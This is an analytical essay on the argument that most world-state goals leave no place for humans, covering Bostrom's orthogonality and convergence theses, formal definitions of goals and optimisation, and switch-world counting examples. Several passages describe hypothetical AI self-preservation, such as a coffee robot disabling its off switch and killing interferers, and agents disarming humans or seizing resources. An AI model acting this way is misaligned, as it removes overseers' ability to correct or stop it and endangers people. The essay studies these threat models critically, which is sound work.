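# Do most goals about the state of the world leave no place for humans?

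## What does the argument claim?

One of the main arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction starts from the idea of a goal as a set of states of the world that an agent tries to bring about. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions for their results. Most such sets do not require humans, so a powerful enough agent with almost any goal would let humanity perish while pursuing it. The agent would not have to hate anyone or malfunction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the argument's best-known defenders, though they word it differently and rely on different parts of it.

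### The five premises

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

- P1: The agent's goal is a target set of world-states.
- P2: The goal gives no weight to human existence.
- P3: The best way to achieve the goal uses up or removes something that humans need in order to live.
- P4: The agent optimises hard enough to prefer that outcome to a slightly worse one with humans in it.
- P5: The agent is powerful enough to get the outcome it prefers.
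- Conclusion: Humans do not survive.

A world-state is a complete description of how the world is at one time, at some chosen level of detail. A goal's target set contains the world-states that count as achieving it.

The deduction does not need P2, although P2 gets most of the attention. If P3, P4 and P5 are true of an agent, people die whatever weight its goal gives them. P2 explains why the agent would not hold back. Suppose an agent can choose between a plan that yields 1,000,000 paperclips and kills everyone and a plan that yields 999,999 and kills no one. If it counts only paperclips and always takes the higher number, it chooses the deadly plan for one extra paperclip. An agent content with 900,000 has no reason to favour either plan. The two agents care equally little about people, but P4 is true only of the first.

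The premises as written concern one agent. The argument extends to "almost any goal" only if P2 and P3 hold for most goals, and "most" has no meaning without a measure, a way of weighting the possible goals.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 wiki page written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, makes a weaker assumption than P1. It counts a system as goal-directed if the system systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. This includes humans, whose preferences are often inconsistent. Grace and her co-authors judge the overall argument suggestive but not watertight. One of their doubts concerns P4. They give the example of a horse, which is weakly goal-directed and economically useful, but might well be worth less if it zealously optimised for something.

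### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility

A final goal, or terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare three agents. One wants as many digits of pi as possible, one wants to fill the universe with diamond, and one wants its reward button to stay pushed. Factories would help all three, because they could make computers to calculate the digits, the diamonds themselves, or walls and weapons to guard the button. None of these agents wants factories for their own sake, and each would abandon them if something else worked better.

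A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In a 2008 talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why an agent needs one, using the example of a machine that plays both chess and checkers, which must weigh the two games against each other before it acts. A target set is the simplest case, with a utility of 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others.

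Utility functions also give "indifference" an exact meaning. An agent is indifferent to humans if its utility is the same whether or not humans exist, all else being equal. All else is seldom equal, because people take up space, eat, burn fuel and switch machines off, so their presence can still affect an indifferent agent's utility.

### Ruling out, silence and harm

"The goal leaves no place for humans" can mean three things, and writers on the subject often slide between them.

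"Leaving no place for humans" can mean that a goal rules humans out, so that no state of the world that satisfies it contains a living person. An agent that wanted a sterile Earth would have such a goal. The phrase can also mean that the goal doesn't specify whether humans exist, so some states that satisfy it include people and others don't. Or it can mean that pursuing the goal harms humans as a side effect, which depends on how the agent pursues it and what else is in the world.

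The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both circulated in 2003, illustrates the argument. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes it as a powerful AI system instructed to make paperclips and clever enough to fool people, amass resources and turn as much matter as it can into paperclips.

The first, modest version of the goal is to have at least 32 paperclips. The actual world already meets it, so the goal plainly doesn't require a world without humans. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) nevertheless gives a reason to worry about it. After building its 32 paperclips, an agent that maximises expected utility could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by acquiring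 resources and has no better option, it keeps acquiring them and checking, and any harm to people comes from that checking.

The maximizing version of the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its utility is the number of paperclips, so it is indifferent to humans in the exact sense that two worlds with equal numbers of paperclips rank equally, whether or not people live in them. But the world with the greatest number physically possible has no matter left for people. If the target set contains only that world, the goal rules humans out even though it doesn't mention them. Whether "make paperclips" is silent or exclusionary therefore depends on how much of the ranking counts as success. The harm could also start long before the agent came near the maximum, for instance when it took over the power stations.

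So showing that a goal is silent does not show that it is dangerous. A commuter's goal of reaching the office by nine is silent about snails, but most snails survive the commute. The argument also needs P3, P4 and P5 to establish the danger.

### Orthogonality and convergence

The argument relies heavily on two theses from Bostrom's 2012 paper. According to one of them, the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he leaves open whether a fully rational being would have to care about morality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future suffering in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom argues that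 he could still be an excellent planner.

The thesis rules out one quick objection to P2, that anything clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to value human life, but it does not establish P2. Bostrom states in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, and critics object to drawing any probabilities from that. He also says that a machine interested only in the decimals of pi is "probably" easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate claim about engineering.

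The instrumental convergence thesis is about the means agents use to reach their final goals. Bostrom calls some instrumental goals convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. The stock example for self-preservation is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. As an article in Scientific American explains, such a robot has an incentive to disable its own off switch, and even to kill people who might interfere, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

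Convergence is the main support for P3, and it could lead an agent to harm humans in two ways. Humans are made of usable matter and live on usable land, so an agent that wants resources has a use for both. Humans may also try to stop the agent or change its goal, which gives it a reason to disarm them even when resources are plentiful. Bostrom is more sure of the first, since he writes that humans "might" be threats but are certainly physical resources.

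He also qualifies the argument more than people who cite him tend to. An agent without an easy way to expand may find that new resources take more effort to acquire than they are worth, and rivals of similar strength complicate the reasoning in ways he does not claim to understand. The agent's best plan may even involve treating people well for a time, but he worries that this would last only as long as the circumstances that favoured it. An agent calculating pi, for example, would stop cooperating with humanity as soon as it expected to get more decimals by destroying it.

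Some goals are also exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible, neither of which would seek more resources.

### From Minsky to Yudkowsky and Soares

The earliest version still in circulation goes back to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take it from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In this version, a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. (The Alignment Forum entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* credits Minsky only with "possibly" originating the idea.) It is hard to find a clearer example of a goal that doesn't mention humans but is pursued in a way that harms them. A world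 that contains a proof can also contain any number of people, so all the damage comes from building the computers. Minsky found such outcomes hard to take seriously because he expected people to test a system thoroughly before deploying it.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) turned the anecdote into a general claim. It describes a set of "drives", tendencies that will be present in any sufficiently advanced AI unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom later complained that the word suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, though nearly everyone has reason to. Omohundro's own example is a chess-playing robot. It resists being switched off because it could then play no more chess. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, and it has no built-in concern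 for whoever gets hurt when it takes them.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, questions whether chess machines are a fair example. It takes Omohundro to be describing AIs of the kind that already exist, which is only partly fair. He did include the systems under discussion at his conference, but he was predicting what they would become once learning and self-improvement had made them powerful. Still, chess is a good test of P1. An ordinary chess program ranks positions on a board, and those positions include nothing outside the game. The robot becomes dangerous only if its goal is about the world outside the game, such as the number of games it actually gets to play and win.

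The argument's most famous sentence appears in an August 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." The surrounding passage assumes P5, since it describes an AI with molecular nanotechnology that can rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky later told the economist Bryan Caplan that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, meaning that the agent forgoes whatever else it could have done with the atoms. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. The economic wording shows how much the argument depends on P4, since an agent that spared everyone might give up something, but very little.

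In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined his two theses with the claim that the first superintelligence, meaning the first system far beyond human ability, might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he wrote that humans are made of "conveniently located atoms" and depend on many more nearby resources to survive. He concluded that the outcome "could easily" be rapid extinction. Benson-Tilsen and Soares followed with a mathematical model two years later. Mark Waser had already argued that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too, and Frank Tipler that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Both objections deny P3, but they are compatible with a goal that includes nothing about humans.

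In *Instrumental Convergence*, also part of the supplement to the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe their worry as "not malice, but indifference". The superintelligence they imagine has anything from a hundred to ten million strange preferences, rather than a single goal like paperclips, and none of them is best satisfied by today's humans being happy, alive and free. They also discuss humans as a threat more than the earlier versions of the argument do. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, and the first has reason to act early because a rival might force it to divide the universe's resources. They stress the "almost" in "almost any goal" because they think a superintelligence that cared deeply about people is possible.

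The claim about preferences is stronger than saying that they don't mention humans, because it concerns what would satisfy them best. But it is weaker than a claim that humans would go extinct. A world without happy and free humans could still contain humans, so the argument still needs P3, P4 and P5 to get from "not best satisfied by" to "nobody left alive".

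## What does it mean to steer the world towards a goal?

In P1, an agent's goal is a target set of world-states. Researchers have defined this idea precisely in several ways, but no definition is standard. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) treats defining "goal" precisely as an open task for mathematicians. He notes that agency comes in degrees, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature to a chess engine that pursues checkmate many moves ahead. The weakest definitions concern only the final outcome.

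### Conditions on the final state

Classical planning is a branch of AI research on finding sequences of actions. A planning problem consists of a starting state, the available actions and a set of goal states, and a plan solves the problem if it ends in one of the goal states. *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (Nau, 2007) gives the example of a crane, a robot cart and a container, which together have six possible states. If the objective is to have the container on the cart, two of the six are goal states, one for each place where the cart can stand. A plan that achieves this has three steps: the crane picks up the container, the cart drives to the crane, and the crane loads the container onto the cart. If the only goal state is the one with the loaded cart at the far location, the plan needs one more move.

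Even very simple planning problems can have far more states than the universe has particles, so planners specify a goal by writing down a few propositions rather than listing every goal state. Any state in which those propositions are true is a goal state. The goal "the container is on the cart" leaves everything else open, including whether the crane still works afterwards. Goals of this kind normally leave most of the world unspecified, because nobody could write down the rest.

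Classical planning also assumes that nothing changes unless the planner acts, so nobody else can interfere. It doesn't allow for utility functions, states to avoid or constraints on the route. Nau thinks these restrictions rule out most problems of practical interest, and he notes that Mars exploration satisfies none of the assumptions.

*Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, distinguishes achievement goals from maintenance goals. An achievement goal must be true in the final state, while a maintenance goal must be true in every state the agent passes through. According to the textbook, maintenance goals are often safety goals. Suppose a hospital wants electricity at six in the morning. A power cut at two is compatible with that achievement goal, but it would violate the maintenance goal of having electricity throughout the night, so whoever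 is responsible for the maintenance goal has to keep watch all night.

The textbook also describes transient goals, which must be true at some point in the plan, and resource goals, such as using as little fuel as possible. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines transient goals differently, as goals that the agent can set aside once it has reached its target. It contrasts them with goals that the agent monitors continuously, such as keeping a bank balance positive.

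A planning problem has a final state because the plan stops, but the world carries on. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by defining a goal as a set of states and a time by which the agent must reach one of them, which can be "now", "next" or "eventually". Simple goals can be joined in sequence or as alternatives. In the paper's example, a robot must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. The paper judges an agent by its probability of satisfying the goal compared with the best possible agent's, and does not otherwise assume that the agent is rational. "Eventually" is a weak condition because an agent satisfies it by reaching a goal state once, even if the world leaves that state a moment later.

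### Degrees of success

A target set is a utility function with two values, 1 for states in the set and 0 for the rest. A function with more values can make finer distinctions between states. It also defines many target sets, since for any number c, the states with a utility of at least c form one. Raising c shrinks the set until only the best states are left. This is why the paperclip goal could either leave open whether humans exist or rule them out, depending on the choice of c.

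The choice of line also affects what an agent does under uncertainty. If outcomes in the target set have a utility of 1 and all others have 0, the expected utility of a plan is the probability that it succeeds. Suppose instead that three possible outcomes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0. A cautious plan is certain to produce the 6, while a risky plan has an even chance of producing the 10 or the 0. An agent that maximises expected utility on this scale takes the cautious plan, because its expected utility is 6 and the risky plan's is 5. An agent whose target set contains only the best outcome takes the risky plan, because the cautious one never produces that outcome. If the target set contains both the 10 and the 6, the agent takes the cautious plan, because it is certain to succeed.

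### Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power

Neither a target set nor a utility function shows how hard a goal is to reach. Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a measure on the outcomes, which can be a simple count if there are finitely many. Take the outcome that actually happened, count the outcomes ranked at least as high, and divide by the total. The smaller this share, the smaller the target. Yudkowsky then converts the share into bits:

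optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Imagine a world that consists of 20 on/off switches. It has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. An agent wants the first three switches on and doesn't care about the rest. The other 17 can be in any position, so 131,072 states count as success, which is one eighth of the total. Steering the world into that set takes 3 bits of optimisation power. If the agent wants one exact state, with every switch in a particular position, it needs 20 bits. Each switch that the goal specifies halves the target and adds one bit. (Which switches might stand for humans is a question for the next section.)

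The measure also works for graded goals. Suppose the agent prefers states with more switches on, whichever they are:

| Switches on | States at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 616,666 | 0.8 bits |
| 15 | 21,700 | 5.6 bits |
| 19 | 21 | 15.6 bits |
| 20 | 1 | 20 bits |

Flicking the switches at random would leave about ten on, so that result scores almost nothing. Going from 19 to 20 adds 4.4 bits, because an agent that accepts only the best outcome is aiming at a much smaller target than one that also accepts the second best.

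These figures count every state equally, but Yudkowsky's baseline is how probable the outcomes would be "in the absence of optimization". If each switch, left alone, has a 90 per cent chance of being on, then all 20 are on about 12 per cent of the time. Getting them all on then counts as about 3 bits of optimisation instead of 20. We have to choose a measure before we can state an agent's optimisation power or say what "most goals" are like.

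Bits also don't measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and forcing it into the right position takes one bit. The second law of thermodynamics requires the agent to put one bit of disorder somewhere else, perhaps by radiating a photon of waste heat, but the agent doesn't care about the photon. Yudkowsky thinks all optimisation moves disorder from the things an agent cares about to the things it doesn't. This suggests how a goal that doesn't mention humans could have side effects. But the photon harms nobody, and thermodynamics alone doesn't determine whether the disorder ends up anywhere that matters to people.

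The preference ordering causes a different difficulty. If you flip a coin 30 times and write down the result, an imaginary mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. The wiki page *Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, describes the general problem that one can always claim a system was optimising for exactly what it did. Yudkowsky's answer is that attributing preferences to a system is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what the system will do next, and if no simpler description is enough. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because we can predict its next flip without supposing that it wants to land heads.

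One commenter on the post also objected that the formula ignores the number of attempts. An agent that stumbles on the right three switches after a million tries scores the same 3 bits as one that sets them immediately. Another asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with bits in an arbitrary domain. The distinction matters less for P5, since an agent that buys its preferred outcome has still achieved it.

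A single outcome may also be luck. Someone flicking switches at random will land in the three-switch target one time in eight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by using probabilities, rather than one result, to define an optimiser. The definition starts with a probability for every state of the world, a function that gives each state a value, and a number for the optimiser's power. The optimiser uses these to produce a new set of probabilities. Optimising means concentrating probability, and an optimiser with zero power leaves the probabilities unchanged. This definition fits the argument better, because P5 is about what an agent can reliably bring about.

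### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a broad range of starting points, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations. It must do this even if something disturbs it along the way.

One of his examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the right answer. From a guess of 1, the first adjustment gives 1.004, and later guesses rise slowly towards 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 in the computer's memory while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and later ones fall back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. The basin is the set of guesses from which the program reaches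 1.414, and the target is the one configuration in which the stored guess is correct.

The basin is smaller than Flint supposes. He includes every number the computer can store, but the code he prints also has a solution at −1.414, and changing the guess to −1 makes the program settle there instead. A guess of 0 leaves it stuck at 0, and a guess of 30 sends it towards infinity. His general point still holds, since he expects every basin to have an edge. He says a system "dies" when it is pushed over the edge, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth going over the edge of its own basin.

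The example also works without a computer. Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If an intruder knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it back up the next day. But if the intruder scrambles the chamber so thoroughly that no living builders remain, no house gets built. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because after a nudge it follows a different orbit.

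Flint points out two differences from Yudkowsky. First, he considers the whole system together instead of separating an agent from the thing it acts on, so a growing tree counts as an optimising system even though no part of it is "doing" the optimising. Second, his test for optimisation is robustness, whereas Yudkowsky's is improbability.

The switches show that bits of optimisation and robustness can vary independently. Suppose a visitor turns on the first three switches and goes home, which is 3 bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure. During the night a cleaner knocks one of them off, and it stays off, so the room is not an optimising system. If a caretaker comes by every hour and turns any of the three switches back on, the room and the caretaker together are an optimising system. The basin then includes all 1,048,576 settings, as long as the caretaker stays fit for work, but the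 target is no smaller and still amounts to 3 bits. A visitor who set all 20 switches as desired and then left would score 20 bits without any robustness.

Flint's definition therefore includes robustness to disturbances, which P5 needs and Yudkowsky's measure omits. People who try to stop an agent are a disturbance in Flint's sense. If the basin includes the states in which they resist, the world still ends up in the target set. But a system can be robust to some disturbances and not others, so people might still be able to reprogram an agent that they can't block. In another of Flint's examples, a robot whose goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley can lift it over a barrier, but a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

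The definition also covers systems that are not agents, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, though Flint calls this a weak degree of optimisation. *Defining optimization* accepts that such systems count and treats agents as the more interesting subclass. It also lists a harder case, a bottle cap, which confines water to a small space without seeming to optimise anything. Flint excludes the cap because a water molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return.

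### What the definitions leave open

All these definitions start from a list of possible states, and someone has to decide how detailed the list should be. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, recommends including only what the planner needs to reason about, so a state might record which location a robot is at but not its exact position. If we divide "on" into three levels of brightness, keep "off" as a single state, and count all four states equally, "on" takes up three quarters of the possibilities instead of half. Turning on a light then drops from 1 bit to 0.4, even though nothing in the room has changed. The level of detail also affects Flint's definition, since including ten dummy switches that always turn themselves off makes the basin 1,024 times larger while the target set stays the same size.

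A target set also doesn't specify when the world has to be in it. "The first three switches are on" could mean at midnight, at some point, or from now on. The target set contains the same 131,072 states in each case, but only the last version gives the caretaker a reason to stay. Flint notices a related problem. Every system eventually runs out of power and falls apart, so he suggests judging a system only up to some chosen time.

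What happens on the way to the target may not count either. Starting with every switch off, an agent can turn on the three it wants. It can also turn on all 20 and then turn 17 of them off again. Both plans end in the same state, so an achievement goal rates them equally. A resource goal that penalised extra flicks would prefer the shorter plan, and a maintenance goal that switch 9 must never be on would forbid the longer one. (Goals can also concern whole histories or the agent's own actions, which is a separate topic.)

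For the argument about humans, the most important gap is that a target set doesn't determine which of its members the agent reaches. Suppose every switch is off again. If the agent turns on its three switches and leaves the others alone, the other 17 stay as they were. If it ends up in a randomly chosen member of the target set, an average of 8.5 of those 17 will have changed. The goal and the optimisation power are the same in both cases, but the agent's method differs. Counting the members of a target set is a guide to what will happen only if that method resembles a random draw. An agent penalised for each flick would leave most of the room untouched, but if the only way to power the first three switches were to rewire the rest, all 17 might change. Flint's tree has the same feature, because if a branch is cut off, the tree still grows to full size but in a different shape.

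### Targets and measures of success

Some of the confusion comes from the word "goal". *Two Notions of a Goal*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes an agent's targets, which are the states it pursues, from the metric it uses to judge how valuable a state is. For an animal, the target might be eating an ice cream, and the metric might be the value conveyed by its brain's reward signal. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, the targets are the states its learned behaviour leads it to pursue, and the metric is the output of the reward function. The author clarified in the comments that "success" in the post means success from the agent's point of view, not that of the people trying to align it.

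The distinction between metric and target is easy to miss in utility theory, because a utility function both ranks the states and is the thing to maximise. In a trained system, the two can differ. Training uses the metric to shape the system's targets, and if training then stops, the targets stay the same whether or not they still score well. P1 is about targets, so someone who knows a system's reward function still has to find out which states the system learned to pursue.

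Steering the world towards a goal may not have a single correct definition. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching a system's behaviour or by examining its internal states. On this view, calling a system goal-directed only means that a certain formal model fits it well. Such a model can still predict harm, but the view does weaken P1 as a claim about what is inside the machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more mildly that describing goals as desires for certain world-states works well for simple cases, such as wanting food during the day, but that goals can also be vague or unstated. One of its examples is the goal of mathematics to discover mathematical truths, and it is hard to say which world-states would achieve that.

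## Do most target states exclude humans?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, claims in *The Problem* that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most of the world-states it could try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. The second claim, about states, can be true when the first, about goals, is false. The world of 20 switches is small enough for us to count both the goals and the states.

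### Counting states and counting goals

Suppose that humans exist only if switches 1 to 10 are all on. The other ten can each be on or off, so 1,024 of the 1,048,576 states contain humans, or 1 in 1,024. MIRI's claim about states is true in this example, since 99.9 per cent of the states contain no humans.

Now suppose that the agent's utility function gives each state an independent random number. Each state is equally likely to get the highest number, so the probability that the best state contains humans is 1/1,024. But this is a strange goal, with little in common with wanting paperclips, because its million numbers are unrelated. Two states that differ only in the position of switch 17 could be at opposite ends of the ranking.

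The result also depends on accepting only the best state. Suppose instead that the target set consists of 1,000 states picked at random. The probability that none of them contains humans is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38 per cent, so the probability that at least one does is about 62 per cent. With 10,000 random states, the probability that none contains humans falls to about 1 in 18,000. A target set of that size is still a fairly demanding goal, because it covers less than 1 per cent of all states and hitting it takes 6.7 bits of optimisation power.

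P1 defines a goal as a set of states, so we could also take "most goals" literally and count every possible set. A set rules humans out only if it omits all 1,024 states that contain them. If we flip a coin for each state to decide whether to include it, the probability of omitting all 1,024 is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. So hardly any sets of states in this world exclude humans, even though most individual states do.

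That isn't very reassuring, because the goal permits humans without making them likely. A random target set of 10,000 states contains only about ten with humans in them, and an agent that doesn't care which state in the set it reaches has about 9,990 others to choose from.

Real goals are not random collections of states. Somebody might, for example, have the goal "switches 11 to 13 on". Of its 131,072 target states, 128 also have the first ten switches on. That is 1 in 1,024 again, the same share as in the world as a whole, because the goal involves none of the switches that people depend on. Knowing that an agent has achieved it therefore gives us no information about whether anyone is alive.

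To see how common silent goals are, we need a larger world, because half the switches in the small one matter to people. Take 1,000 switches, ten of which must be on for humans to exist, and a goal that names three switches at random. The chance that it names none of the ten is

990/1,000 × 989/999 × 988/998 ≈ 0.97

so about 97 per cent of these goals don't mention anything that humans need. If the goal is equally likely to want each named switch on or off, the other 3 per cent split roughly evenly. Half of them want a human switch off, which rules humans out. The other half only want human switches on, which suits people but doesn't guarantee that the remaining human switches will be on too.

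More detailed goals are more likely to rule humans out. A goal that specifies 100 of the 1,000 switches does so about 40 per cent of the time, and one that specifies 500 does so 94 per cent of the time. A goal that specifies every switch allows only a single state, which gives the earlier figure of 99.9 per cent.

These results depend a good deal on the choice of ten human switches in a thousand. In the small world, where people depend on half of the switches, a goal that specifies three at random rules people out 59 per cent of the time. We don't know the equivalent proportion for the real world. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and a simple goal can specify one of these. Achieving "no oxygen in the atmosphere", for example, would kill everyone. But most simple goals written down at random, such as goals about the number of paperclips or the digits of pi,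 neither require these conditions nor rule them out.

### Humans are already here

The counts so far leave out the present state of the world, in which humans exist. Suppose switches 1 to 10 are on today, switches 11 to 13 are off, and an agent wants the last three on. If it changes as little as possible, nobody dies. If it is equally likely to end up in any state in its target set, humans survive with probability 1/1,024.

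The small share of target states that contain humans threatens humans only if the agent moves the world far from its current state. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also attributes the danger to the instrumental goals that almost any goal gives rise to.

Changing as little as possible is not always enough to keep people safe. If the agent in the 20-switch example goes to the nearest of the 10,000 random target states, breaking ties at random, it typically has to flip two switches, which could include ones that humans need. By my count, humans survive about 27 per cent of the time. That is far better than 1 in 1,024, but much worse than with the simple goal, whose nearest target state never requires flipping switches 1 to 10.

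People often assume that whatever a goal omits will disappear from the world once somebody optimises for the goal. A comment on the post *On the fragility of values* points out that this doesn't follow. The modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. MIRI uses an example that goes the other way, the crabgrass on a construction site. The builders have nothing against crabgrass, but it doesn't survive, because the building covers the ground it grew on. Neither the carbon dioxide nor the crabgrass appears in anyone's goals, so their absence from those goals can't explain why one is plentiful and the other is gone. (Why a powerful agent might behave more like the builders is the subject of the next section.)

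Some versions of the argument use an idea from thermodynamics to get around this. In the comments on *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a LessWrong post, the post's author restates a critic's position as the view that there are many dangerous world-states and few safe ones, so most powerful agents would move to a dangerous one "in the spirit of entropy". He thinks this is reasonable for agents that already have power, but doubts that an agent would acquire dangerous amounts of power by accident.

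The comparison with entropy has another weakness. We can predict what a gas will do by counting its possible arrangements because it is equally likely to end up in any of them. An agent follows a plan, which may lead to a very unusual state in the target set, and that state may be better or worse for humans than a typical one.

### No measure is privileged

Nothing so far tells us which of these counts is the right one. Here are four ways of weighting goals in the world of 1,000 switches, ten of which humans need:

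| Which goals count, and how much | Share that rule humans out |
|---|---|
| Exact states, all equally | 99.9% |
| Lists of required settings, all equally | 98% |
| The same lists, with short ones weighted heavily | 1% |
| Sets of states, all equally | almost none |

The two middle rows contain the same goals but weight them differently. Each goal is a list that can require a switch to be on, require it to be off, or leave it open, so there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ lists. If they all count equally, a typical list specifies about 667 switches, and the chance that it requires none of the ten human switches to be off is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent. For the other row, I gave half the total weight to goals that specify one switch, a quarter to those that specify two, an eighth to those that specify three, and so on. This change in weighting alone lowers the share of goals that exclude humans from 98 per cent to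 1 per cent.

The share of states that contain humans also depends on how we describe the states, even if every state counts equally. If we record only whether there are people, there are two states, and half of them contain humans. If we use the 20 switches but also distinguish a million ways for people to spend an afternoon, each of the 1,024 human states becomes a million states, while the empty ones stay as they were. Humans are then present in 99.9 per cent of all states. Empty worlds also have details we could record, such as the arrangement of rubble, so the share depends on how finely we describe empty worlds compared with inhabited ones.

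The vast majority of possible arrangements of atoms presumably contain no people, since living bodies are very particular arrangements. Counting arrangements is a reasonable way to predict what matter does when left to itself, but it isn't obviously a way to measure how common different goals are, because we have no reason to think that an agent is more likely to want something if more arrangements of atoms would satisfy it.

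"Random goal" has no definite meaning until someone explains how to pick one. Mathematicians have known about this kind of problem since the nineteenth century, when Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen. It is one third if you join two random points on the circumference, one half if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

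Some people respond to this uncertainty by treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely. MIRI compares them to someone who thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of winning the lottery because he will either win or lose. I think this objection is right. But we can calculate the odds in a lottery because we know how many tickets there are and that each is equally likely to be drawn, whereas we don't know how many possible goals there are or whether they are equally likely. The analogy therefore doesn't support any other figure, and MIRI's case has to rest on its other claim, that many different goals would lead an agent towards the same dangerous means.

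One could weight goals by simplicity, on the grounds that simple goals are easier to specify or learn. One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The Alignment Forum's entry *Complexity of value* describes the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules can't capture them. If that is true, weighting by simplicity gives very little weight to goals that spell out what a good human life requires. Yudkowsky's entry of the same title concludes that an AI that directly wants simple things won't do acceptably right things.

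This makes P2 more plausible, but it doesn't show that simple goals rule humans out. In the switch world, most of them are silent.

If we measure a goal's simplicity by the length of its shortest program, the result depends on the programming language. My weighting above penalised a goal for each switch it named, but in a language with a word for "all", "all switches off" is also a very short goal, and it leaves nobody alive. Maximising goals raise the same problem. "As many paperclips as possible" is only five words long, but its target set may be a single, extremely detailed state of the universe. Because a short description can pick out a tiny target, a simple goal doesn't necessarily leave most of the world open.

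*Against Instrumental Convergence* has the same problem, though it uses a counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion, that most minds are fairly safe. It argues that if we search at random for a mind that can run a paperclip factory, we will probably find one that runs it just well enough to pass our test. Afterwards, that mind might shut down or sit in an empty loop. One commenter replied that claims about a "random program" are largely meaningless without a specified distribution, since for any such claim you can construct a distribution that makes it true.

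The author then explained that he had in mind drawing from all possible programs that pass some simple test, with shorter programs given more weight. He didn't think a different choice would change his conclusion, but he had already admitted in the post that the smallest minds able to pass the test might be utility maximisers. If so, his weighting would favour the dangerous minds.

Talk of "most goals" can still be useful, but these points limit what we can conclude from it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) qualifies the convergence thesis with the words "in a certain sense". With some further premises, it concludes only that we shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that the agent we have built won't pursue a convergent goal. That conclusion can hold despite a lot of disagreement about the measure, because it requires only a reasonable chance that the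 agent's goal is one of the dangerous ones. The same disagreement would undermine a claim that 99.9 per cent of goals are deadly.

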